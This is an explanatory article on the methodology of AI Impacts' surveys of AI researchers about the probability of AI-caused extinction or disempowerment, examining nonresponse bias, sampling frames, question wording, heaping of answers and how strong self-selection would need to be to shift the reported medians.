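# Nonresponse, sampling and question wording in surveys of AI researchers' catastrophe probabilities

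## The surveys, their questions and the headline numbers

Several groups have asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The most quoted answers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the AI Impacts survey), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024.

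In January 2024, headline writers turned the first of these figures into the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed that claim. The dispute revived in September 2026, when AI Impacts published its newest survey wave and a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times reported the researcher's estimate in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

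### Who runs the survey, and whom it invites

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, which works on questions about the future of AI that bear on present decisions. The grantmakers Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the work reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 survey waves. An ethics committee at the University of Bonn approved the project, and the team registered the 2023 questionnaire and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a striking analysis afterwards. AI Impacts has a stake in the subject, though. Its blog carries pieces arguing that AI is a doom risk, next to posts about the survey's methods.

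AI Impacts builds its sampling frame, the list of people it can invite, by collecting the names of everyone who published at certain leading AI venues in the previous year and looking for their email addresses. In 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and the team wrote to a random half of the authors. For 2023 it added ICLR, a third machine learning conference, the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Adding these venues seems to have changed the results little, since the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same opinions as the full sample.

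The list includes only people with a recent paper at one of these venues, so a student with one accepted paper qualifies but a senior engineer who builds large models and publishes nothing does not. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that covered the newest wave on 4 October 2026, the survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The survey therefore measures opinion among people who publish academic AI papers, a group close to, but not the same as, "AI experts" in the everyday sense.

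The questionnaire is long, so the software gives each respondent a random selection of questions, and for some topics it also picks one of several wordings at random. For instance, half of the respondents estimated the probability that machines would reach a milestone by a given year, while the other half named the year by which the milestone would have a given probability. If two groups differ only by chance, any gap between their answers beyond sampling noise must come from the wording. Random assignment does not correct for an unrepresentative set of respondents, because it happens after people have decided to take part.

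### Four questions about extreme outcomes

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology explains that every respondent met the subject of extinction-like outcomes twice, and that four versions of the question were in use. In 2023 all respondents received the long-run impact question, and each of them also received one of the other three:

- The general question. Respondents state the probability that "future AI advances" will bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
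- The loss-of-control question. The outcome is the same, but the cause is now "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question. This is the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. AI Impacts did not ask it in 2022.
- The long-run impact question. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five kinds of impact on humanity. Two of these are good ("extremely good" and "on balance good"), one is roughly neutral, and the other two are "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

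About half of the 2023 respondents got the general question and about a quarter each got the loss-of-control and 100-year questions.

The first three questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so a respondent who expects machines to rule humans permanently without anyone dying can still give a high number. The general question sets no deadline. Unlike the others, the long-run impact question assumes that the powerful machines will be built and has respondents divide a fixed total of probability between the worst outcome and the alternatives. Extinction appears in it only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

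AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's survey as a rerun of the two earlier ones with nearly identical questions. Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey's general question to 241 language models and compared their answers with those of the 2023 respondents, but warns that the models are probably repeating published expert polls.

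### Results of the four waves

For each wave, the table gives the number of people who answered (n) and their answers to the four questions. The 2022 and 2023 figures come mainly from Grace and colleagues. For 2023, the mean for the general question comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), whose survey reused the question, and the mean for the 100-year question comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which took it second-hand. The December 2024 figures are the ones Portfolio reported from the AI Impacts write-up, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Czech technology site SMARTmania gives the same median and a mean rounded to 18% in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A dash marks a missing figure or a question that AI Impacts did not ask in that wave.

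| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | – | about 4,270 | 20,066 (18,459 to working addresses) | 19,874 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |
| Response rate | – | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| General question | – | n = 149 | median 5%, mean 16.2% (n = 1,321) | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Loss-of-control question | – | n = 162 | median 10% (n = 661) | – |
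| 100-year question | – | – | median 5%, mean 14.4% (n = 655) | – |
| Long-run impact question, "extremely bad" | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% (n = 559) | median 5%, mean 9% (n = 2,704) | – |

The 2022 medians were also 5% or 10%, based on 149 people who answered the general question and 162 who answered the loss-of-control question. For December 2024, Portfolio also pools the three extinction questions. Across 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance and 26% giving at least 25%. That wave has fewer analysed responses than total responses because the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

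All of these answers predate 2025. The newest wave appeared 21 months after researchers completed the questionnaire at the end of 2024, so its answers do not reflect anything AI systems have done after that year.

In 2023, 64% of respondents to the long-run impact question put some probability on both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists still gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". The 5% median therefore comes from a group in which many people expect AI to go well but do not rule out that it goes terribly.

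### Median, mean and heaping

Suppose ten researchers answer the general question, and their answers are 0%, 0%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 60%.

The median is the middle answer. For ten people, it lies halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. Both are 5% here, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 161 divided by ten, or 16.1%. The median and mean of this invented group are nearly the same as those of the real respondents in 2023.

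In the example, the three most worried researchers contribute 135 of the 161 points. If the last of them had said 20% instead of 60%, the mean would have dropped to 12.1% and the median would have stayed at 5%. The means in the table are so far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers, and no answer can be far enough below 5% to balance them, since nobody can go lower than zero. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent said, because the mean is more affected by a small group of very worried people who might have been unusually keen to reply.

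Heaping means that answers pile up on round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Respondents typed in their own numbers and could have entered 3.5% or 0.02%, but people asked for a probability tend to choose a round one. In the example, nobody says 4% or 7%. If two of the three people who said 5% had said 10% instead, the fifth and sixth answers would both be 10%, and the median would double from 5% to 10%. The mean would rise only from 16.1% to 17.1%.

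In the 2023 survey, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the general question, 41% on the 100-year question and 51% on the loss-of-control question. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. Few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the loss-of-control share as 51.4%. If about ten of the 661 people who answered that question had said 5% instead of 10%, its median would have fallen below 10%.

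The rise in the headline figure from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024 needs the same caution. About 47% of all answers to the three extinction questions in 2023 were 10% or higher, compared with 51% in the newest wave. The headline figure therefore doubled while the share of answers at 10% or above rose by four or five percentage points and the mean of the general question rose by about two. Some increase in worry is plausible, but it would be a misreading to say that researchers became twice as worried.

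Heaping can also keep the median from showing a change in opinion. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome on the long-run impact question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years. The share of people at or above a threshold is often more informative, since a median of heaped answers can double because of a few replies or stay the same while opinion shifts.

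### Three suspected artifacts

Critics suspect that the 5% and 10% figures are artifacts, meaning that their size comes from how they were measured. They suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer, that the wording pushed answers up, and that people cannot state small probabilities consistently.

The question here is what the median would have been if every invited author had answered a neutral question with a carefully considered number. Nonresponse, sampling and question wording are separate concerns from whether the researchers are right about AI. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research but not in forecasting, and they advise against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

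The true median might be far below 1%, say one in a thousand. In that case the typical author regards an AI catastrophe as a remote possibility, and the published figure badly misstates opinion in the field. Or the true median might be only somewhat lower than the published figure, perhaps 2% or 3%. That error would be worth correcting, but the typical author would still see a 2% or 3% chance that AI ends or permanently cripples human control of the future. An argument that establishes the smaller error does not establish the larger one, and people who call the number an artifact do not always make clear which they mean.

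A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 wave, suspected that many AI researchers do not worry much about the risks, may never have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently from those who responded. The 15% response rate leaves plenty of room for this kind of error, which survey researchers call nonresponse bias.

Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience answered a close variant of the general question, and the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection among the likely reasons for the gap with the 2023 survey, along with the changed wording, the use of answer bands, and two years of AI progress since then. People who attend such an event select themselves much more strongly than researchers who open an emailed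 invitation, and AI Impacts kept its invitations vague about the topic to limit this effect. Selection could also bias results the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

The true median could be far below 1% only if more than half of all invited authors put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 1%. In 2023, 58% of respondents put it at 5% or higher, so the nonrespondents, who were the majority, would have to hold very different views. A much smaller difference would bring the median below 5%, since that would happen if 49% of all invited authors, rather than 58%, put the probability at 5% or higher.

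A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should not matter. The AI Impacts survey found large framing effects on other subjects. In 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but others who were asked about every occupation gave a date of 2116, 69 years later. Wording might also inflate the catastrophe probability. But to dismiss that probability as a framing effect, some equally fair wording would have to cut the median from 5% to a small fraction of 1%. The medians on the general and loss-of-control questions, 5% and 10%, differ only by a factor of two.

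Respondents may also have understood the question differently from newspaper readers, answering with disempowerment in mind where readers see extinction. In that case the published median would still be a fair record of their answers, but the median for extinction alone could be far lower. A headline that presents the published number as the probability of extinction would then be wrong.

**Unstable small probabilities.** Few people have practice in telling a chance of 1 in 20 from a chance of 1 in 2,000. Someone who finds an AI catastrophe unlikely but cannot dismiss it may type 5% because it is a familiar small number. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked the question. Estimates were far lower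 when people first saw example odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues think that training in quantitative work may protect AI researchers from swings of that size, and they note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. The second point is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about its risks.

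If the question format inflated the answers, a true median far below 1% would mean that most authors, given a finer scale or a few reference points, would change their 5% to something like 0.1%. A somewhat lower median would mean that they would lower it by less. With self-selection, there is a fact about what the authors who didn't respond would have said. But if answers depend on whichever numbers a person happened to see beforehand, there may be no settled opinion for a better survey to uncover. "The true median" would then mean only the result of whichever method of eliciting probabilities researchers consider least bad.

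## Fielding records: who was invited and who answered

Fielding records are the counts and dates that a survey team keeps while it collects answers, and they show how many authors the survey lost and how. AI Impacts may fail to find an author's address, or the email may bounce. The author may ignore the email, open the questionnaire and leave, or stop partway through. A dead address has little to do with its owner's opinion of AI, but a researcher who reads a question about human extinction and closes the page may well be reacting to the subject.

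### From the author list to the last question

For the October 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues report these counts:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected from papers | about 21,800 | – |
| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 92% |
| Opened the questionnaire | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 85% |
| Reached the end | 2,650 | 95% |

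The team looked for addresses in the authors' 2022 papers, in other AI publications and elsewhere. It could not reach about 15% of the authors because their addresses were missing or no longer worked. Many of them had probably changed jobs or finished a degree, and there is no obvious reason to expect their views about AI to be unusual.

By far the largest loss came next, when 15,189 of the 18,459 people with working addresses (82%) never opened the questionnaire. Some must have read the invitation and decided against it, but others probably never saw it because it went to a spam folder or an account that nobody reads. People who never saw it cannot have stayed away because of the topic. Nobody knows how many people are in each group, so 82% is an upper limit on the share of authors who could have chosen not to take part at this stage.

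Another 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything. According to AI Impacts, they could see at most three pages before having to answer something, and only the third mentioned human extinction, so many of them probably left before reaching it. Critics would suspect this group most of leaving because of the questions. But even if all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, counting them would lower the share of people at 5% or above from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall to just under 5%, still far above 1%.

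Unit nonresponse is when an invited person does not take the survey at all, and item nonresponse is when a person takes it but skips a question or stops before reaching it. In the AI Impacts survey, only a fraction of the 2,778 respondents answered each extinction question because the questions were randomly allocated, though critics have often suspected item nonresponse. One of the three extinction questions was answered by 2,637 respondents, or 95%, and 2,704 answered the long-run impact question, the only one that people could not skip. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, still got answers from 90%.

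Katja Grace works through a worst case in the AI Impacts FAQ. She assumes that the 5% who stopped early were the least worried 5%, and that the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. This calculation is convincing for 2023 because too few answers were missing to change the median.

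Dropout was much higher in 2022 than in 2023. Only 536 of the 738 respondents in 2022 (73%) finished the questionnaire, and 559 answered the long-run impact question. Between the two waves, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. If all 179 people who didn't answer the question in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36%. A less extreme version of this assumption would explain part of the drop, so the fall may be partly due to a smaller share of unworried people dropping out in 2023. The median was 5% in both waves, so the headline figure does not depend on the 2022 dropouts.

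### The 2024 wave and its mistaken invitations

The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the two figures may not have the same base, because the 15% counts only working addresses. If the 19,874 invitations in the newer wave include addresses that didn't work, the comparable 2023 rate is 2,778 out of 20,066, or 14%. Even then, the rate fell by more than a quarter, so nonresponse could have biased the newer wave's 10% median more than the 2023 wave's 5% median.

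Of the 2,052 replies, 472 (23%) came from people invited by mistake, which leaves 1,580 from real authors. Portfolio does not say how the mistake happened. The team starts from names on papers and then searches for addresses, so some invitations may have gone to a different person with the same name.

The mistake also makes the response rate among real authors uncertain. If the wrongly invited people were as likely to reply as the real authors, that rate was also 10%. If they were less likely to reply, it was higher. If all of them replied, there were only 472 of them, and the remaining 1,580 responses came from the other 19,402 people invited, a rate of 8%.

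It is unclear whether people were also invited by mistake in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the answers the team excluded, such as probabilities that fell for later years, but the list includes no mistaken invitations. AI Impacts' page on the newest wave still gives 2,778 respondents for 2023, so either the 2023 invitation list had no such errors or nobody checked it in the same way. If 23% of those respondents were invited by mistake, about 640 would have to be removed. The effect on the median would depend on how their answers compare with those of real authors. AI Impacts could help settle this by publishing the answers of the 472 people it removed in 2024 next to those of the 1,580 it kept.

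### What the invitation gave away

The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people would not decide to answer because they worried about extinction. The emails did contain some clues, since they named some of the researchers and their affiliations, including AI Impacts, Oxford and Bonn, and linked to earlier surveys in the series. AI Impacts points out that the abstract of the 2016 paper covers only the timing of AI milestones and that the web page on the 2022 survey mentions extinction only some way down. Someone who had read press coverage of the earlier surveys would have known to expect questions about extinction anyway.

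Grace doubts that many people recognised the survey or its authors. In 2024 four respondents mentioned her first name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. A better argument is that the 2016 wave, which AI Impacts ran when hardly anyone had heard of it, had a somewhat higher response rate and the same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome. Recognition should also have been most common among people who studied in the United States. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, compared with 10% for people who took their first degree in Asia. If worried fans of the project were raising the medians, one would expect the US group to have the higher one.

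In 2022 Grace also tested different logos and affiliations on the invitations, using combinations of Oxford, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Californian organisation known for warning that AI could kill everyone). Some invitations had no logo. Each combination of logos had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders raised the overall rate to about 17%. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but with no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, and Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace attributed this to noise.

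She calls the trial "not a careful scientific experiment". She wanted more replies, so she sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time and kept the versions that seemed to work. With this method she could have noticed a large effect but not a moderate one.

Even a more careful trial of response rates would not show whether a logo changes who answers while the number of respondents stays the same. If the logo of an organisation known for its fear of AI persuades ten worried people to answer and puts off ten unworried people who would otherwise have answered, the response rate is unchanged but the respondents are more worried. To detect this, Grace would have to compare the risk answers of people who saw different logos, but she reports only their response rates.

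### Payment and reminders

Payment also works against self-selection, by giving people who have no interest in the topic a reason to take part. In 2023 Grace and colleagues tested it on two pilot groups, each with 5% of the collected addresses, or about 1,000 people. They offered one group $50, which could go to charity instead, and offered the other nothing. They invited both groups on 11 October. They write that the response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, but they don't give the two rates. They then offered the reward to everybody, including the group that had at first been offered nothing.

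Payment probably brought in people who would not have responded out of interest in the subject alone. Most respondents needed about 16 minutes, and $50 is decent pay for that even among well-paid researchers. However, the payment company could not send rewards to some people, and people in some countries could only choose a donation, which may have lowered the response rate in those countries.

The pilots could also have tested self-selection directly. If interest in AI risk is a strong reason to answer, people who answer for free should be more worried than people who answer for $50. Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison. It would have been weak, because the unpaid group was also offered $50 within days, and 1,000 people might have produced only 50 to 100 answers in that time. An unpaid group five times as large would have given a useful estimate but lowered the overall response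 rate. Grace mentions a related test that she has not carried out, in which some people would be paid much more than $50 to see how the results change.

The team also sent an announcement before the invitation, replied to researchers who wrote back with concerns, and sent at least four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. In 2022, 8% to 9% of people answered the first invitations, and the final response rate was about twice that, so roughly half of the respondents needed a reminder.

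Survey researchers also often treat late respondents as a rough stand-in for nonrespondents, because a person who answers only after the fourth email came close to not answering at all. If the people who answered in the first two days gave much higher probabilities than those who answered in the last two, that would suggest that nonrespondents would have given even lower ones. Matching answers would be evidence against a strong bias. Grace and colleagues do not publish this comparison either, but they have put the anonymised answers online, so an outsider could make it if the files include response dates.

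The test would be limited, since someone who answers late because of a conference deadline may have little in common with someone who deletes every email about the future of AI. Still, the team would learn more about nonrespondents from this test than from any other check it could run on data it already has.

### Respondents compared with nonrespondents

To learn about the people who didn't respond, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents from the 2023 list. They used public sources to make their best guess at each person's gender, region, career stage, citation count and type of employer. The table shows the differences in response they found, alongside what members of each group said about risk.

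| Group | How often its members responded | What its members said about risk |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Less extreme expectations in general, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invited author | 59% gave at least 5% to "extremely bad", against 58% of everyone |
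| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invited author | Median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% in North America and Europe |

Response rates differed considerably between groups, but this has little effect on the median. Industry researchers answered much less often than academics, but both groups had a median of 5%, so weighting industry properly doesn't change the figure. Highly cited researchers were also harder to reach, and their answers were almost the same as everyone else's. Correcting for the missing researchers from Asia would raise the extinction estimates slightly, whereas critics suspect it would lower them.

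Correcting for women's lower response rate would lower the reported probabilities slightly. If women made up 12% of invited authors but 8% of respondents, and were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give a probability of 5% or more, restoring their share would lower the overall proportion giving 5% or more by less than one point. The estimate that women responded less often is also uncertain, because women make up only about a tenth of each of the two samples, or a few dozen people.

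Answers vary more clearly with time in the field than with citations. On the long-run impact question, 54% of people with five or more years in their current field gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years and 48% of those with twenty or more. The median for the most experienced group is therefore just under 5%. If this group was also less likely to answer, as highly cited authors were, the survey slightly overstates the worry in the field. But the group is a small part of the field, since the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, and its median is still far above 0.1%.

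This comparison shows only whether respondents resemble nonrespondents in traits that an outsider can look up, which usually excludes their views on extinction risk. Two assistant professors in Germany might have the same number of citations, but one worries about AI while the other finds the worry silly. If the first answers the survey and the second deletes the email, no correction for gender, region or seniority will reveal this bias. The demographic evidence rules out distortion from missing a type of person who happens to be less worried, but worried people within every type could still be more likely to respond.

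### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

Grace's best answer to this difficulty comes from 2023, when AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had already thought about what smarter-than-human machines would do to society. The five possible answers included "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this"), "a little" (for example, the subject had come up in conversation a few times) and "a great deal" (it had been a particular interest).

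Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal". Grace uses this as a rough upper limit on how many belong to the AI safety community, people whose main concern is preventing an AI catastrophe. She thinks they are probably more likely to answer, and a few wrote to make sure their colleagues had been invited. But if the least worried nine tenths of the sample were typical of the field, removing the other tenth would barely move the median.

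She then looks only at the people who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who can't remember thinking about the impact of smarter-than-human machines seem unlikely to take a 15-minute survey out of fear of them. AI Impacts concludes that highly concerned people are not responsible for the 5% median, since it stays the same without them.

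An appendix table in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* contains an oddity that needs resolving before we test this argument. On the long-run impact question, it reports that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a probability above 10% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Taken at face value, this gap would imply that worry rises steeply with interest, and that a survey that attracts interested people must be badly skewed.

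The 71% can hardly be right, though. Another table in the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The first table also reports the share who gave more than 10% to an extremely good outcome, which is 41% among people who had thought more. If the 71% and the 41% were swapped by mistake, the correct shares for extremely bad outcomes would be 41% among people who had thought more and 34% among those who had thought less, which combine to 38%, the same as the whole sample. The swap is an inference from the published numbers, but if the 71% were correct, several other figures in the paper would have to be wrong.

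With that correction, the gap between the groups is modest. It is somewhat larger on the extinction questions, where the median was 9% for people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% for people who had thought little about it. Interest in the subject therefore goes with higher estimates, and a survey that attracted interested people would be biased upwards. But this bias cannot explain a 5% median, because the people who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

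It is harder to tell whether the uninterested respondents represent the uninterested nonrespondents. A person may have given the subject little thought because it never came up, or because they heard about it once and found it ridiculous. Both kinds of people would tick "a little", but the second kind might be less inclined to take a survey on the future of AI for $50.

Suppose a survey invites 100 authors who have thought little about the subject. Of these, 40 have an open mind and would say 5%, and 60 consider it nonsense and would say 0.1%. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second answer, the survey gets eight answers of 5% and three of 0.1%. The median of this subgroup is 5%, as observed, although most of the people it is meant to represent would have said 0.1%.

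For this to happen, open-minded authors must be four times as likely to answer as dismissive ones, even though neither group has thought much about the issue and the invitation does not mention it. Whether that ratio is believable depends on calculations of how strong self-selection would have to be. Grace's argument removes the most natural reason for it, a strong personal interest in AI risk. A weaker reason remains, which is that people who find talk about the future of AI pointless might ignore anything with that label.

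Grace also argues against this by pointing out that only 5% of respondents left early in 2023. If unworried people had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, many who had not expected them should have quit once the questions appeared. But those questions came at the end, when respondents had done most of the work and stood to get $50, so even an annoyed researcher had good reason to type a number and finish. Someone who deletes the invitation email has put in much less effort. The low dropout rate is good evidence that the answers of those who started are nearly complete, but it is little evidence about the decision to start.

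### Twelve refusals and the worry about funders

In 2024 the invitation emails included a link where people could quickly explain why they didn't want to take the survey. Of the roughly 18,000 people who did not respond, twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they thought such research would lead to advocacy for slowing down AI and to attention for "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems", and that they wanted to prevent this.

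Some people do have such motives, and they probably would have given low probabilities. Grace says this tiny poll could suggest that about 10% of nonrespondents refused because of their opinions, though she thinks that figure is too high. In the 2023 wave, 10% of nonrespondents would be about 1,570 of the 18,459 people with working addresses. If all of them would have given less than 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and everyone else was like the respondents, the share of authors at 5% or above would drop from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%.

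Twelve answers, however, are too few to estimate the number of refusers precisely. The people who explained themselves may also be unusual, and as Grace notes, "don't have time" can mean that the topic does not seem worth the time. People who were afraid of AI might have been more willing to spend fifteen minutes on it.

Critics have also worried that the researchers might want to please their funders. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little need to please anyone. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then feel obliged to the funders to reintroduce that bias.

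This answers the charge of deliberate distortion fairly well. It does not address the possibility that the team and its funders share a belief that AI is dangerous, and that this belief unintentionally influenced their choices. Outsiders can check for such influence, since the questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, the team registered the 2023 analysis plan in advance, and the questionnaire and anonymised answers are public. These records would reveal a biased choice of questions, but not whether some recipients ignored the email because of who sent it.

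### Researchers who were never on the list

Even if every invited author had answered, the survey would have covered only the people on its sampling frame. Nonresponse corrections cannot account for anyone outside it.

Some limits of the frame are harmless. In 2022, for example, the team wrote to only a random half of the authors because it split the addresses with another survey. The expansion to six venues in 2023 might have mattered more, but Grace and colleagues' detailed comparison of old and new venues concerns the timing of AI progress. The two groups' forecasts differed by about three months for when machines will outperform humans at every task, and by about six years for the automation of all occupations. For the risk questions, the better evidence that the expansion made little difference is that the medians were the same in 2022 and 2023.

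A bigger problem is that every author of a paper counts equally, from the student who ran some of the experiments to the professor who leads the laboratory. Respondents had a median of five years in their area, so most are early in their careers. It would therefore be wrong to read the results as the views of the field's leading scientists, although highly cited respondents gave nearly the same answers.

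Researchers from the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented among those invited, because company researchers who publish nothing get no invitation. Industry researchers who were invited in 2023 were also less likely than academics to respond.

It is unclear which way this shifts the median. Some current and former employees of leading AI companies have publicly warned about losing control of AI, but people who speak out are not a random sample of their colleagues. Others may have joined because they expect AI to go well. In 2023 the industry respondents gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions and leaned slightly more towards good outcomes than academics did, with a median of 30% for "on balance good" compared with 25%. But "industry" includes anyone with a paper and a corporate employer, including chip makers and banks. Researchers at a few leading companies could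 hold very different views without changing these medians.

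## How strong self-selection would have to be

Fielding records don't show whether worried researchers were more likely to answer than unworried ones with the same background. But we can calculate how much more likely they would have to be for the published figures to be wrong by a given amount, then judge whether a difference that large is believable.

### Bias in a mean and bias in a share

Every invited author has some chance of answering, which survey statisticians call a response propensity. Every author also has an opinion, here the probability that he or she would give to an AI catastrophe. The standard expression for nonresponse bias in a mean is:

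bias = (covariance of response propensity and opinion) ÷ (mean response propensity)

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is the average, over everyone invited, of each author's difference from the average propensity multiplied by their difference from the average opinion.

Suppose half the authors would say 1% and have a 10% chance of answering, while the other half would say 9% and have a 20% chance. The true mean is 5%, and the mean chance of answering is 15%. Each author's chance of answering is 5 percentage points from its mean and each author's opinion is 4 points from its mean, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. Dividing by 0.15 gives a bias of about 1.3 points, so the survey's mean would be about 6.3%.

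If propensity to respond and opinion are unrelated, the covariance is zero and there is no bias, however few people answer. If everyone's chance of answering halves, the covariance and the mean propensity both halve, and the bias stays the same. A low response rate therefore does not create bias by itself, but it leaves more room for it. One half of the sample can be three times as likely to answer as the other half when 15% of people respond, but not when 90% do.

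The headline figures depend on shares, such as the share of authors who would give at least 10%. Let s be that share among respondents, and let k be the relative response rate, meaning how many times likelier those people are to answer than everyone else. Then:

true share = (s/k) ÷ (s/k + 1 − s)

For example, out of 100 respondents, 38 give a probability of at least 10% and 62 give less. If k is 2, people in the first group were twice as likely to respond as people in the second, so the 38 should count as 19. The true share is then 19 out of 81, or 23%.

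The formula is exact even if people within each group differ in their chance of answering, as long as k is the ratio of the two groups' average response rates. But k may change with the threshold, because people who would say 50% may be much keener to answer than people who would say 5%.

### The 2023 answers at different relative response rates

The long-run impact question suits this calculation best because nearly all respondents answered it. In 2023, 57.8% of them gave a probability of at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and 38% gave at least 10%. The table applies the formula to both shares. The last two columns show how many people on each side of the 10% threshold must have answered, given the survey's 15% response rate.

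| k | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% | Response rate of those giving at least 10% | Response rate of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 58% | 38% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.4 | 49% | 30% | 19% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% | 34% | 11% |
| 5.5 | 20% | 10% | 57% | 10% |

Modest self-selection would be enough to put the true median below 5%. The true median is below 5% if fewer than half of all authors would give 5% or more, which requires a k of about 1.4. If 17% of the authors who would say 5% or more answered, and 13% of the rest, a field with a true median just under 5% would have produced the 2023 survey result.

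Raising the median takes stronger selection than lowering it, and in the opposite direction. The median would reach 10% only if authors who would say less than 10% were about 1.6 times as likely to answer as the others. Joshua Blake, commenting under Grace's summary of the 2023 wave, called the published median an upper bound on the true one for AI researchers. As far as self-selection goes, he is right unless unworried authors were considerably more likely to answer than worried ones.

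A drop in the median to just under 5% would be a small correction, but even a drop to zero would take less selection than one might expect. At least 64% of the respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave the extremely bad outcome more than zero, so k would have to be at least 1.8 for the true median to be zero. The exact figure, which can be calculated from the anonymised answers, is higher if other respondents gave some probability to the bad outcome but none to the good one. A zero on this question may also stand for a small number, since people who divide 100% among five outcomes may not bother with a tenth of a percent.

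The large minority who gave 10% or more is much harder to explain away. Even if k were 3, one author in six would give an answer that high. For the share to be only one in ten, k would have to be about 5.5, and 57% of the worried authors must have answered a survey that only 18% of people with working addresses opened. On the general question, where 47% gave at least 10%, k would have to be about 8, which would mean that about 70% of the worried authors answered. Response rates that high are close to impossible, because so many invitations probably went unseen.

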